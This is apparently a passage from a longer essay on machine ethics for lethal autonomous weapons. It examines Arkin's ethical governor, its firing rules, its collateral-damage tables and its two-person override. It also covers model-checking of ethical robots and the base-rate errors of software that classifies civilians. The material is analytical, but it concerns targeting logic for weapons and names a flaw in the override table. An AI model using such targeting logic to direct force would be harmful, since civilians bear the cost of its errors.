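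The research rested on the "major assumption" that machines could reliably tell the two apart. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner conceded that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. The governor does not improve this ability, because it works on identifications that other software has already made.

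### The rule for firing

The governor evaluates an attack only if someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force, there is a military necessity, and a person has accepted responsibility. It then works through four questions in order.

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it does not attack.
2. Is every active prohibition false? If even one is true, the governor blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
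3. Is at least one active obligation true? If none is, the robot carries on with its mission without attacking.
4. Can the software find a weapon and an aiming point that keep the expected harm acceptable? If it can, the robot attacks.

Write F₁ to Fₘ for the active prohibitions and R₁ to Rₙ for the active obligations. For an identified target, the rule is then:

attack only if (not F₁ and … and not Fₘ) and (R₁ or … or Rₙ) and the expected harm is acceptable.

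Checking prohibitions first resolves, without contradiction, the conflict between an order to destroy every vehicle in a zone and the law that protects ambulances. The robot does not attack the ambulance, so in effect it refuses the order, a feature that has had both defenders and critics.

Adding a prohibition can never cause an attack that the governor would otherwise have blocked, but adding an obligation can, because a single true obligation is enough. This is a good reason for the responsibility advisor's requirement that an operator read every obligation before a mission.

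Missing information affects obligations and prohibitions differently. If the robot fails to notice that a vehicle belongs to a convoy, the obligation to attack convoys stays false and the robot does not fire. If it fails to notice a hospital, the prohibition that protects hospitals also stays false, so it does not block the attack.

### Choosing a weapon and weighing the harm

For the fourth question, Arkin drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The principle adds to the doctrine of double effect a duty to try to reduce even unintended harm to civilians. Arkin's group implemented this duty as a search by a program called the collateral damage estimator.

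The estimator begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position from which that weapon would work and rejects those that break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the "carnage" from the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, then keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that is still too high for the importance of the target, it moves to a less effective weapon and starts again. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

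The simulated aircraft could choose among weapons with figures like these, which the group made up for the purpose:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a convoy of 2 to 4 vehicles | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

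For each weapon, the radius for non-combatants is twice the radius for combatants. The estimator thus treats a bomb as able to hurt civilians at distances where it cannot be relied on to stop soldiers, which is cautious about both civilian harm and military effect.

The prototype uses a second table to decide how much collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, is too much. The table gives each target a level of military necessity, here simply a priority from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and relates it to four levels of collateral damage.

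| Collateral damage | Necessity 1 | Necessity 2 | Necessity 3 | Necessity 4 | Necessity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Low | No attack | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Medium | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| High | No attack | No attack | No attack | No attack | Attack |

Levels 3 and 4 are identical, and at level 5 the table contains no restrictions, although the prohibitions still apply. The group called the entries "purely hypothetical". Whether any such table could capture the legal duty of proportionality is a separate, much harder question.

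### The cemetery and the convoy

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. An unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route over two kill zones. All its permitted targets had a military necessity of 2. The programmers set the underlying controller to attack every enemy it identified, to give the governor attacks to stop.

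In the first scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The group modelled it on a case the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated aircraft identifies the soldiers, and its controller orders an attack. The evidence generator's assertions include that the target is in the kill zone, that the robot has identified it, that it is a group of soldiers, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the target's identification and location meet the conditions of the cultural property prohibition. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible.

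In the second scenario, the enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. At the start, no prohibition is true, but the obligation to engage convoys is. The estimator selects the GBU-12 and tests release positions. It rejects one because the circle of structural damage covers the hospital, which the laws of war protect. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, which would be too much harm for a priority 2 target. It then finds a position from which the bomb would destroy the convoy and leave both buildings standing. Anyone in the taxi might still die, as no release position for this bomb removes all danger to civilians. However, the table permits low collateral damage at priority 2, so the governor permits the attack.

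The two scenarios protect places in different ways. The cemetery stops the attack because the soldiers are near it, while the hospital, which is also close to the target, only limits where the bomb may fall. A commander could defend either approach, but it seems odd for a cemetery to have wider protection than a hospital. The difference comes from how the programmers wrote the two constraints, and it would be easy to miss in a long list. The apartment building has weaker protection than either, since at priority 5 the table alone would have let the bomb hit it.

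Using a Hellfire missile instead of the bomb might well have spared the taxi, since by the group's own figures the missile harms civilians only within 20 feet. It would also have had a much smaller chance of destroying the convoy. The estimator never evaluated the missile because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as the harm is within the table's limit. It therefore minimises harm for that weapon but not across all the weapons on board. Walzer's principle seems to require more than that, or at least a comparison of the weapons.

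Both simulations ended as the designers intended, which shows that the software applied its constraints correctly in these cases. But the designers had written the constraints, drawn the maps and chosen the weapon figures themselves. They did not measure how often the governor would go wrong in situations they had not prepared, or compare it with human pilots. They tested it only in simulation, although the project page, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, notes that MissionLab can also control real robots. The simulations did not test whether an aircraft could tell an armed fighter from a mourner through a camera.

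### Deontic logic in the design, simpler logic in the prototype

The governor's design allowed constraints to take their logical form from propositional or deontic logic, and the group cited the 2006 article by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello as its example. The design diagram labels the component that applies the constraints "Deontic Logic", but the prototype used propositional logic.

Propositional logic treats whole statements as units that are true or false, and joins them with words such as "and", "or" and "not". It has no operator for "ought". In the prototype, the word "prohibition" appears in the constraint's type field, outside the formula. The logic establishes only that the target is near a landmark. An ordinary program reads the type field and stops the weapon because a programmer wrote an instruction to do so.

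Arkin later described the work as using first-order predicate logic, which adds variables and phrases such as "for every building" to propositional logic. But his group's published formula about cultural landmarks contains no variables, so it needs only propositional logic. Arkin told Robohub in an interview that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are so explicit in many cases. He and his colleagues thought deontic logic was better suited to healthcare and other settings that call for deeper reasoning.

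The simpler logic makes each check quick and ensures that it always finishes, because the governor already has a truth value for every statement and only has to combine them. Chisholm's paradox cannot arise, since the governor never derives one duty from another. Speed, termination and the paradox were serious problems for the prover of 2006, and Arkin's 2007 report listed real-time reasoning with modal logics, which include deontic logic, among the work still to do.

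The governor can reason about very little. It cannot represent obligations between robots, or the duties that follow when somebody breaks a rule, unless a programmer foresees the case and writes a constraint for it. The designers said that other reasoning engines could replace the prototype's Lisp interpreter, so a future version could in principle have used a deontic logic prover.

### A guilt score that takes weapons away

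The governor acts before an attack, using an estimate of the harm. The ethical adaptor deals with estimates that turn out to be wrong. It keeps a number that Arkin's group called guilt, while stressing that the robot feels nothing. The number can only rise during a mission, unless an operator intervenes.

After each attack, the robot uses its own sensors and reports from people nearby to assess the damage, then compares the result with the estimate it made beforehand. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set amount, the adaptor adds to the guilt score. Criticism from operators can also raise the score. The robot's weapons fall into classes by destructive power, each with its own threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the score passes a class's threshold, the adaptor switches off the weapons in that class. At the maximum score, it switches off all the weapons,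 and the robot can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance.

The group adapted its formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. In the test, the amount added was a scaling factor *a* multiplied by the sum of four items:

- the number of friendly casualties, with infinite weight
- the number of civilian casualties, with a weight of 1
- civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, with a weight of 50
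- damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed, with a weight of 25

The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The robot is therefore penalized less for the same mistake when military necessity is higher.

In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter with bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two kill zones on a mission of medium necessity. It bombs an enemy unit, expecting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor counts each kind of damage as one step worse than predicted:

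0.75 × (0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

A score of 57.75 out of a maximum of 100 is enough to switch off the bombs, so the helicopter uses a Hellfire missile against its next target. More civilians die than predicted, the score reaches the maximum, and the adaptor shuts off all the weapons. They stay off until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission afterwards. The group also planned for the robot to derive new prohibitions from such a review, but had not built that part.

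The adaptor is attractively simple. The robot becomes less destructive after a mistake, whatever the cause, and nobody has to diagnose the fault during the mission. In Arkin's survey of opinion on lethal robots, whose respondents were mostly young, educated men, just under half thought guilt would be useful in a military robot, and three quarters opposed giving one anger.

But the robot's own assessment adds to the score only for harm it did not predict. If the governor's estimate had allowed for the deaths in the taxi, the score would have stayed at zero unless an operator objected. The weights are also odd, since one friendly casualty disarms the robot completely, while a civilian casualty within the permitted number has a weight of 1. Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily and warned against using them in real missions. Even with better numbers, the mechanism would depend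 on somebody finding the bodies, and in the simulation ground troops happened to be in the area.

### The responsibility advisor and the two-person override

The last component concerns the people in charge, and Arkin and colleagues had built part of it by 2009 as an extension to MissionLab. Operators enter their name, military identity number and the date of their last training, which the software checks against a server. They then choose from missions that a commander has approved. The software shows the obligations one at a time in plain text, each followed by related cases from the news, and operators must acknowledge every obligation. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, operators type their name to accept responsibility, and the software sends the constraints to the governor.

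In a small feasibility test, an experimenter played a new user on two missions. One was the cemetery scenario. The other came from video footage in which an American Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, and the pilot is then told to kill the wounded survivor. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for both. The experiment tested only the display. Later experiments would have to show whether real operators would read the screens or click through them, as people do with software licences.

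The advisor also controls overrides. The governor's verdict is a variable called permission-to-fire, which is either true or false, and an override reverses it:

| Governor's verdict | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack at once, without giving reasons. To permit an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must each enter a code, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The software first lists each constraint that the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator must tick them off one by one. It then notifies higher authorities, and the design also calls for a message to military lawyers and international authorities. After such an override, the designers no longer considered the robot autonomous. They regarded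 it as an extension of the soldiers who gave the order, and held those soldiers fully responsible.

Taken literally, the table's four-line rule has a flaw that is easy to overlook. Suppose the governor permits an attack and an operator overrides it to keep the robot from firing. A moment later, a bus full of civilians drives up and the governor changes its verdict to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses the new verdict too, so the operator's emergency stop now lets the weapon fire without the second person's code. A programmer could prevent this by cancelling the override whenever the verdict changes, or by using separate controls for "stop" and "permit".

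The designers themselves had doubts about the override. They took the idea from Walzer, who allows leaders to break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe. They generally advised against using it and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that operators could not order a violation. Without it, they wrote, "the system can only err on the side of not firing". Removing the override does stop operators from wrongly firing when the governor forbids it, but the governor can still wrongly allow an attack if it has not detected a hospital.

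## What logical checking can guarantee

A governor can permit an unlawful attack because the sensors missed a hospital or because a programmer made a mistake. Suppose the evidence generator should post "target in proximity of a medical facility" when a hospital is less than 500 metres from the target, but a programmer has typed "more than" instead of "less than". When the sensors detect a hospital 200 metres from the target, the generator does not post the evidence, and the governor permits the attack even though the prohibition is correctly worded. People who call a robot's ethics "formally verified" may mean any of three kinds of checking, and only one would have caught this mistake.

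### Three senses of "verified"

Arkin's prototype checked rules while it ran. Each time the controller proposed an attack, the governor checked whether each stored formula was true of the current data. In the example, the governor would do this correctly and still permit the attack, because it accepts the evidence generator's assertions without checking them.

Bringsjord's method requires a proof that a particular action is permitted, and a short, separate program can recheck that proof. If that program is sound, a bug in the much larger software that searches for proofs may make the robot refuse a permissible action, but it cannot make the robot accept a faulty proof. The mistyped comparison would still do the same harm, because it would add the false premise that no hospital is near, and permission would follow from the premises by valid steps.

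Program verification proves that the checking software itself meets its specification for every input. If the specification requires the assertion whenever a hospital is within 500 metres, the typing error makes the proof fail, and the engineers find it before anyone flies the aircraft.

Arkin's group did not attempt a proof of this last kind. The passage Schneier quoted from the 2007 report lists formalisms, design criteria, recommendations and test scenarios, and the group then demonstrated its prototype in simulation. The Lisp interpreter, the evidence generator and the collateral damage estimator remained ordinary, unproved software.

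Later writers have sometimes blurred the difference. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) wrote that satisfying a constraint brings "a mathematical certainty that a particular state will never be reached", and cited Arkin's work as an example of using constraints to guarantee obedience to the laws of war. In Arkin's governor, only the value of a formula is certain, given the assertions on the blackboard at that moment. Nallur did add that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate.

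### A robot, two humans and a hole

Researchers in Liverpool and Bristol later proposed proving an ethical decision procedure correct. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) liked the idea of a governor but objected that nobody could be certain it would choose the most ethical option. They worked on a "consequence engine" that Winfield's group had designed. Before each move, the robot simulates every available action and scores the result for each party, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If all the actions are equally safe for the human, the robot chooses the one that is safest for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least bad for the human, so it will bump into a person to keep that person out of the hole.

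Winfield's group had tested the engine on small wheeled robots, with other robots playing the humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which software tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system. This requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step, and at each step each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The team checked the Java program itself, so the results hold for the code that ran and not just for a simplified description of it.

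They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human. They did prove the weaker claim that a human does not fall if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. A second tool, which calculates probabilities, showed that human 1 never falls in and that human 2 does so with a probability of 0.71875.

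That last figure shows how little a true theorem can guarantee. The robot always moves first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which puts the hole between it and human 2. When human 2 gets into danger, the robot has no safe path to them, so the theorem does not apply. A commander told only that the robot provably saves everyone it can reach would not expect it to lose one of two people in almost three out of four runs.

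The printed theorem also has a problem with its brackets. For human 1 it reads

□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □ ¬B(r, h1(hole))

Here □ means "always" and B(r, p) means that robot r believes p. The intended meaning is that whenever the robot believes human 1 to be in danger and within reach, it will never believe that human 1 has fallen. But the first □ covers only the part before the arrow, so the formula applies only if the robot believes at every moment that human 1 is in danger and within reach. It does not believe this at the start, because the humans have to move at least once before it can tell that they are in danger. The printed formula is therefore true of any robot that starts in this position, even one that pushes people in. The error may be only on the page and not in the file that the model checker read, but a proof cannot reveal errors of this kind.

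Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and had the model checker attach every combination of four bad outcomes to each, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only when it predicts the same for every other action. This result is closer to what the designer of a governor would want, because it does not depend on a particular map. But the engine looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless move that leaves only bad ones. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, and people have to supply its priorities.

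In a later system, an agent chose between plans for an unmanned aircraft in an emergency. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how a planner offers the agent several plans, each labelled with the principles it would break, such as avoiding collisions with people or obeying the rules of the air. Model checking showed that the agent picks a plan that breaks a principle only if its ethical policy ranks every alternative as worse. Nallur objects that the method assumes a single, foreseen context and only one plan that could apply. The second objection looks mistaken, because the agent's job is to compare plans. The first is fair, and it matters more for a weapon than for a civil aircraft, because an enemy will try to create situations that the designers did not foresee.

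### A guarantee with two conditions

Even the best proof of this kind shows only that, if the sensor reports are true and the specification is right, the software never chooses a forbidden action.

Researchers have mostly assumed that the sensor reports are true. Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's case studies supply the information about targets as part of the scenario, and that other ethical reasoners rely on very simple mechanisms or on an "oracle" that supplies the facts. The theorem about the hole concerns the robot's beliefs, which were correct in the grid because the simulator supplied them. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a robot with Arkin's governor classifies people correctly where fighters may not wear uniforms.

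In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study funded by the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) expected a robot's decisions to use lethal force to rest on probabilities, not certainties. A conclusion derived from uncertain premises is itself uncertain. Suppose permission to attack depends on five facts, and each report has a 2% chance of being false. All five are then true in at least 90% of cases, but in the others the proof guarantees nothing, even if the reasoning is flawless.

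The specification can fail even when every report is true. A governor's designer has to decide in advance which rules to include, as Nallur notes, so the robot can be trusted only in the situations the designer anticipated. In an example Lin and colleagues take from the discussion of Asimov's robot stories, a criminal divides a bombing among several robots. One places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none of them knowingly harms anyone. An engineer could prove that each robot obeys its rules, because the fault is in the specification, which covers only one robot at a time. Armies that plan to use robots in groups would have to specify what the group may do.

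Lin and colleagues also asked whether the laws of war and the rules of engagement are consistent with one another and clear enough to program. A theorem prover can help with consistency, as it did when it showed that the care robot would have had to sell drugs, but it cannot make a vague rule clear.

Any guarantee also depends on the weapon in the field running the software that the engineers proved correct. Outsiders have no simple way to check this. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) even claims that engineers can determine whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law only by capturing, dismantling and testing it.

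### Objections from software engineering

Fleischman (2015), in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, judged the ethical governor as a software project and called it a fantasy. Fleischman argued that combat changes too fast for anyone to mark off a closed context and describe everything in it, and cited two other critics of machine ethics, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who had concluded that a complete moral reasoner would need "a God's eye view". Large software projects are also bound to have some unforeseen failures, and because their teams change over the years, it may be impossible to work out afterwards whose mistake caused a failure.

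Fleischman compared the ethical governor to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s known as "Star Wars". The computer scientist David Parnas withdrew from that programme in 1985, arguing that nobody could trust its software. Fleischman wanted computer scientists to refuse to work on ethical governors too.

The *Vincennes* case is the best evidence of what logical checking can and cannot guarantee. Three American ships were coordinating their radar data when, by Fleischman's account, the Iranian airliner received a tag that had belonged within the previous hour to a friendly fighter coming in to land. Because the fighter had been descending, the airliner's flight could be misread as an attack. Fleischman thought that even an undergraduate should have caught the error. A governor on the *Vincennes* would have received the same false data as the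 crew. But the case also supports verification, because the requirement that no tag refer to two aircraft within a set period is easy to state and probably not hard to prove, though someone would have had to think of it first.

Testing has its own limits. Lin and colleagues warned that a robot's program may contain millions of lines, and that users of ordinary software still find new errors after its release. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. Fleischman added that legal scholars who favoured testing each new weapon had not suggested where anyone could test it in wartime conditions.

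These objections are strong against a whole weapon but weaker against the governor's core, which only combines values of "true" and "false". Engineers could verify the core, but it depends on perception software that is far larger and much harder to specify, so verifying the core would not remove the most likely source of error. Fleischman considered all such technical arguments secondary to the moral objection that a governor that made killing look ethically justifiable would help to justify war as a permanent condition of human life.

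### What a robot cannot compute

Fleischman also cited a mathematical argument against ethical weapons. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, based it on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program A existed, a programmer could use it to write a program A′ that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. A′ runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, A′ would stop if and only if it did not stop, so A cannot exist.

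In the moral version, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for controlling a railway switch and hands over the complete source code. A robot must detain the engineer if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and must otherwise let her go. To show that no robot can always get this right, Englert and colleagues take an arbitrary program B with its input and build switching software around it. Given an input *n* characters long, this software runs B for *n* steps and throws the switch if B has stopped by then. The software always finishes quickly, but some input makes it throw the switch if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always judge the engineer correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

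In one military example, army drones land on self-driving vehicles, inspect the autopilots' programs, and must use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious.

The theorem is sound, but it shows rather little about armed robots. Englert and colleagues call their situation artificial and concede that such cases might be rare, because the result concerns the worst case. Arkin's governor never has to judge arbitrary software, and its checks always finish. The theorem also does not rule out a robot that never kills wrongly. The drone could try one input after another on a copy of the autopilot and attack only after finding one that causes a crash. It would never attack a harmless convoy, though it might search forever without being able to clear one. No robot can correctly identify both harmful and harmless cases every time, but a weapon that holds its fire when in doubt does not need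 to.

Englert and colleagues thought it best never to develop autonomous weapons, but they also wanted regulators to require a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof from every manufacturer of intelligent machines. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the manufacturer can write the program with its proof in mind, and checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. Englert and colleagues were more worried that governments would misuse the undecidability theorem to excuse a war crime as a "provably" unavoidable malfunction.

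### Written rules and learned behaviour

Logical proof requires written rules, and not everyone thought these were the best way to make a robot behave. Lin and colleagues compared "top-down" design, in which people program the rules, with "bottom-up" design, in which the robot learns from trial, error and feedback. A robot bound by rules might "simply do horrible things" in a situation its programmers had not imagined. Learning alone would leave a robot with nothing to fall back on in situations beyond its experience, and the neural networks of the time provided no explanation for their actions.

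They preferred a robot that learns but is also constrained by some fixed rules. They wanted it to have a "virtuous partial character" suited to a particular military role, and commanders would send it only into situations where that character worked. For the near future, they recommended programming the robot to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement steadfastly. But they also wrote that nobody can program a robot for every eventuality, least of all in war, so it must learn.

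A robot that combines fixed rules with learning is harder to verify than one that uses only fixed rules. If the robot keeps learning after the proof is complete, the proof no longer applies to it, unless the proof covers only a part that learning cannot change. The aircraft system that Dennis and Fisher describe limits its proof in this way. Its planner may use learning or other methods that are hard to verify, and the proof covers only the agent that chooses among the plans.

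Arkin left learning out of the governor's decisions. *Humanitarian Algorithms* counts this as a fault because the governor depends completely on people to adjust it, but Arkin intended that dependence. In a passage of his 2009 book that Fleischman reproduces, he wrote that a battlefield robot should not be able to "derive its own beliefs" about the morality of lethal force, but should apply what humanity had already laid down in the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Excluding learning also suits his responsibility advisor, since an operator can hardly accept responsibility for rules that may change during the flight. The one kind of learning his group planned was to derive new prohibitions after a mission, which could only have made the robot more restrained.

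Lin and colleagues expected machine learning to remain rudimentary for the immediate future, but in the 2010s neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures became the usual way for machines to recognise objects. These networks made machine perception far better, but also made it harder to say what a proof about perception would prove. An engineer can specify "less than 500 metres from a hospital", but nobody has a comparable formula for "looks like a hospital", and a network's own criteria are spread over millions of numbers. Researchers can prove, for instance, that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture will alter the label a network gives it, though such a proof does not show that the label is right.

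Arkin's governor requires only a class and a degree of certainty, so a neural network could supply its labels. But a network's score for a label may not match how often labels with that score are correct, especially in places unlike those in its training images. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot might then misidentify far more than one target in ten.

### Cheaper proofs

Verifying software used to take so much labor that engineers had good reason not to do it, even for the parts of a system they could specify. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write proofs about software, which greatly reduces the labor required. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a proof checker can test it.

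An army could now plausibly afford proofs for much of the software around a governor. Engineers might prove that the evidence generator compares distances correctly, that the interpreter evaluates every active prohibition, and that the weapon never fires against the governor's current verdict without two valid codes. Trying to prove the last property would have exposed the flaw in Arkin's override table that could turn an operator's emergency stop into permission to fire.

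A proof can still be narrower than the word "verified" suggests. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. Freedom from memory errors is also easy to specify, because it means much the same thing for every program.

The conditions for a lawful attack differ between missions. A language model could draft a formula for "near a cultural landmark", but people would still have to judge whether the formula matched the law, because a proof checker cannot. Making proofs easier to produce also does not make a sensor report more likely to be true.

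## Turning distinction and proportionality into machine rules

The ban on attacking civilians fits into one line of logic:

for every *x*, Civilian(*x*) → not Attack(*x*)

A theorem prover can reason from a rule against attacking civilians, and Arkin's governor could store it as a prohibition, but neither program can establish who is a civilian. That depends on grounding, the link between a symbol in a rule and what sensors detect. A kill zone is easy to ground because a satellite receiver supplies a position to compare with the zone's boundaries. "Civilian" is much harder to ground because it is a legal status, and a camera records only shapes and movements.

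### Who is a civilian

Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines civilians roughly as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces. In a war between two uniformed armies, a machine might often be able to identify combatants by their uniforms. But *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic arguing for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, pointed out that the countries likely to field them first had mostly been fighting insurgents, who often wear no uniform and try to blend in with civilians. Soldiers in such wars have to recognise fighters by what they do.

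The law allows for this. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so the rule needs a condition and a time:

for every *x* and *t*, Civilian(*x*) and not TakesPart(*x*, *t*) → not Attack(*x*, *t*)

The formula is still short, but lawyers have not agreed on what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Firing a rifle clearly counts and baking bread for the fighters does not, but they disagree about driving ammunition to the fighters. Even an agreed definition would not show whether a man digging beside a road at night is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. The two may look identical from the air because the difference lies in his purpose.

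The roboticist Noel Sharkey made the best-known technical case against leaving such judgements to machines. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he wrote that a robot's sensors might show that something is a human but "could not tell us much else", and that British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras with hooded jackets. He added that a computer can carry out only fully specified instructions, and that no existing definition of a civilian could be turned into code. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and Protocol I defines civilians only by what they are not. Even with good sensors and a good definition, a robot would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret what they see.

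Sharkey's point about sensors has held up least well. He thought machines might manage some visual discrimination in narrow settings within fifty years, but vision software already identifies rifles, vehicles and uniforms in pictures.

The negative definition is also less of an obstacle than he made it out to be. "Everyone who is not a combatant" is easy to express in logic, and under Protocol I a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A programmer can therefore make "civilian" the default and require evidence before the software treats anyone as a combatant. Somebody still has to decide what counts as evidence and how much doubt is too much. Arkin's design uses a certainty threshold to set the acceptable level of doubt.

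The objection about common sense is harder to answer. Sharkey illustrated it with a real weapon, the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives onto the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy can recognise an enemy radar, but it cannot detect whether the radar stands at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

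Paul Bello, who co-wrote the 2006 logic proposal, and the philosopher Marcello Guarini made a related objection. In a passage quoted by Human Rights Watch, they wrote that when combatants and noncombatants are both present, telling them apart "frequently requires the attribution of intention". They added that a system without emotions could not predict people's emotions or actions from its own states. The 2006 method takes its facts as premises, and by this argument a robot might be unable to establish a crucial one.

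Human Rights Watch went further than the quoted words, concluding that only a soldier with emotions can understand another person's emotional state. Guarini and Bello's sentence rules out only predicting others by consulting one's own feelings. A machine might instead learn from many examples how frightened people move. Language models can already infer what the characters in a story probably feel and intend, though a drone would have to work out from a few blurred figures much of what is stated outright in a story.

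In the report's example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise that the children are playing and their mother is afraid, whereas a robot might register two armed people and a third one charging. The example shows how much of the relevant evidence a rule about weapons would leave out, but it does not establish that robots would do worse than soldiers, who have made similar mistakes.

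Surrender is difficult for similar reasons, with less time to decide. Human Rights Watch imagined a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The person on the ground may be badly wounded, slightly wounded, knocked over by the blast or pretending, and in some of these cases a second shot would be a crime. The governor has a rule against shooting people in those cases, but other software has to recognise them first. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, counted this recognition, along with telling targets apart on the spot, among the "profound technological challenges" still to be met.

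### Ninety-five fighters and ninety-five civilians

Even software with a low error rate can mark many civilians for attack when fighters are a small share of the population. If a town of 2,000 people includes 100 fighters without uniforms, software that correctly labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians will flag 95 fighters. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the 1,900 civilians, which is another 95 people, so half of those it marks for attack will be civilians.

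The robot breaks no logical rule in any of these cases. Its rule forbids attacks on civilians, but its stored facts list all 190 people as combatants, so a log of its reasoning would contain 190 valid proofs.

The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the fraction of people who are fighters, *s* the share of fighters that the software flags, and *f* the share of civilians that it flags, then

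share of flagged people who are fighters = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.05, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, this gives exactly one half.

A stricter threshold makes the software flag fewer civilians but also miss more fighters. The rate of this trade-off depends on the software, so the figures in the lower two rows are only illustrations.

| Setting | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
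|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95% of fighters, flags 5% of civilians | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| Finds 80% of fighters, flags 1% of civilians | 80 | 19 | 19% |
| Finds 50% of fighters, flags 0.1% of civilians | 50 | about 2 | about 4% |

In the last row, half the fighters go undetected and can keep fighting. Logic cannot determine where the threshold should be. A commander whose unit is under fire will want to lower it, while the people in the town have good reason to want it raised.

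A 90% certainty threshold would prevent this only if the software's certainty estimates were accurate for this town. Suppose engineers tuned the software on pictures in which half the people were fighters, and 95% of the people it flagged in those pictures were fighters. The software would then report 95% certainty for a person it flags in the town, and the target would pass, even though only 50% of the people it flags there are fighters.

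The governor's design also lets a robot look again from another angle before it attacks, but the second look will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A farmer whose long-handled tool resembles a rifle from the east will probably seem to be carrying one from the west too. If the errors were independent and the error rates stayed the same, the second look would leave about 90 fighters and 5 civilians as targets, a huge improvement. Because the errors tend to repeat, the actual improvement would probably be smaller.

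The proportion of civilians in an area matters as much as the software. On a battlefield with 1,900 fighters and 100 civilians, the same classifier would flag 1,805 fighters and 5 civilians. About one flagged person in 360 would be a civilian, compared with one in two in the town. This is the best argument for keeping such weapons away from towns, and Arkin eventually relied on a restriction of that sort.

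### Hospitals and other exceptions

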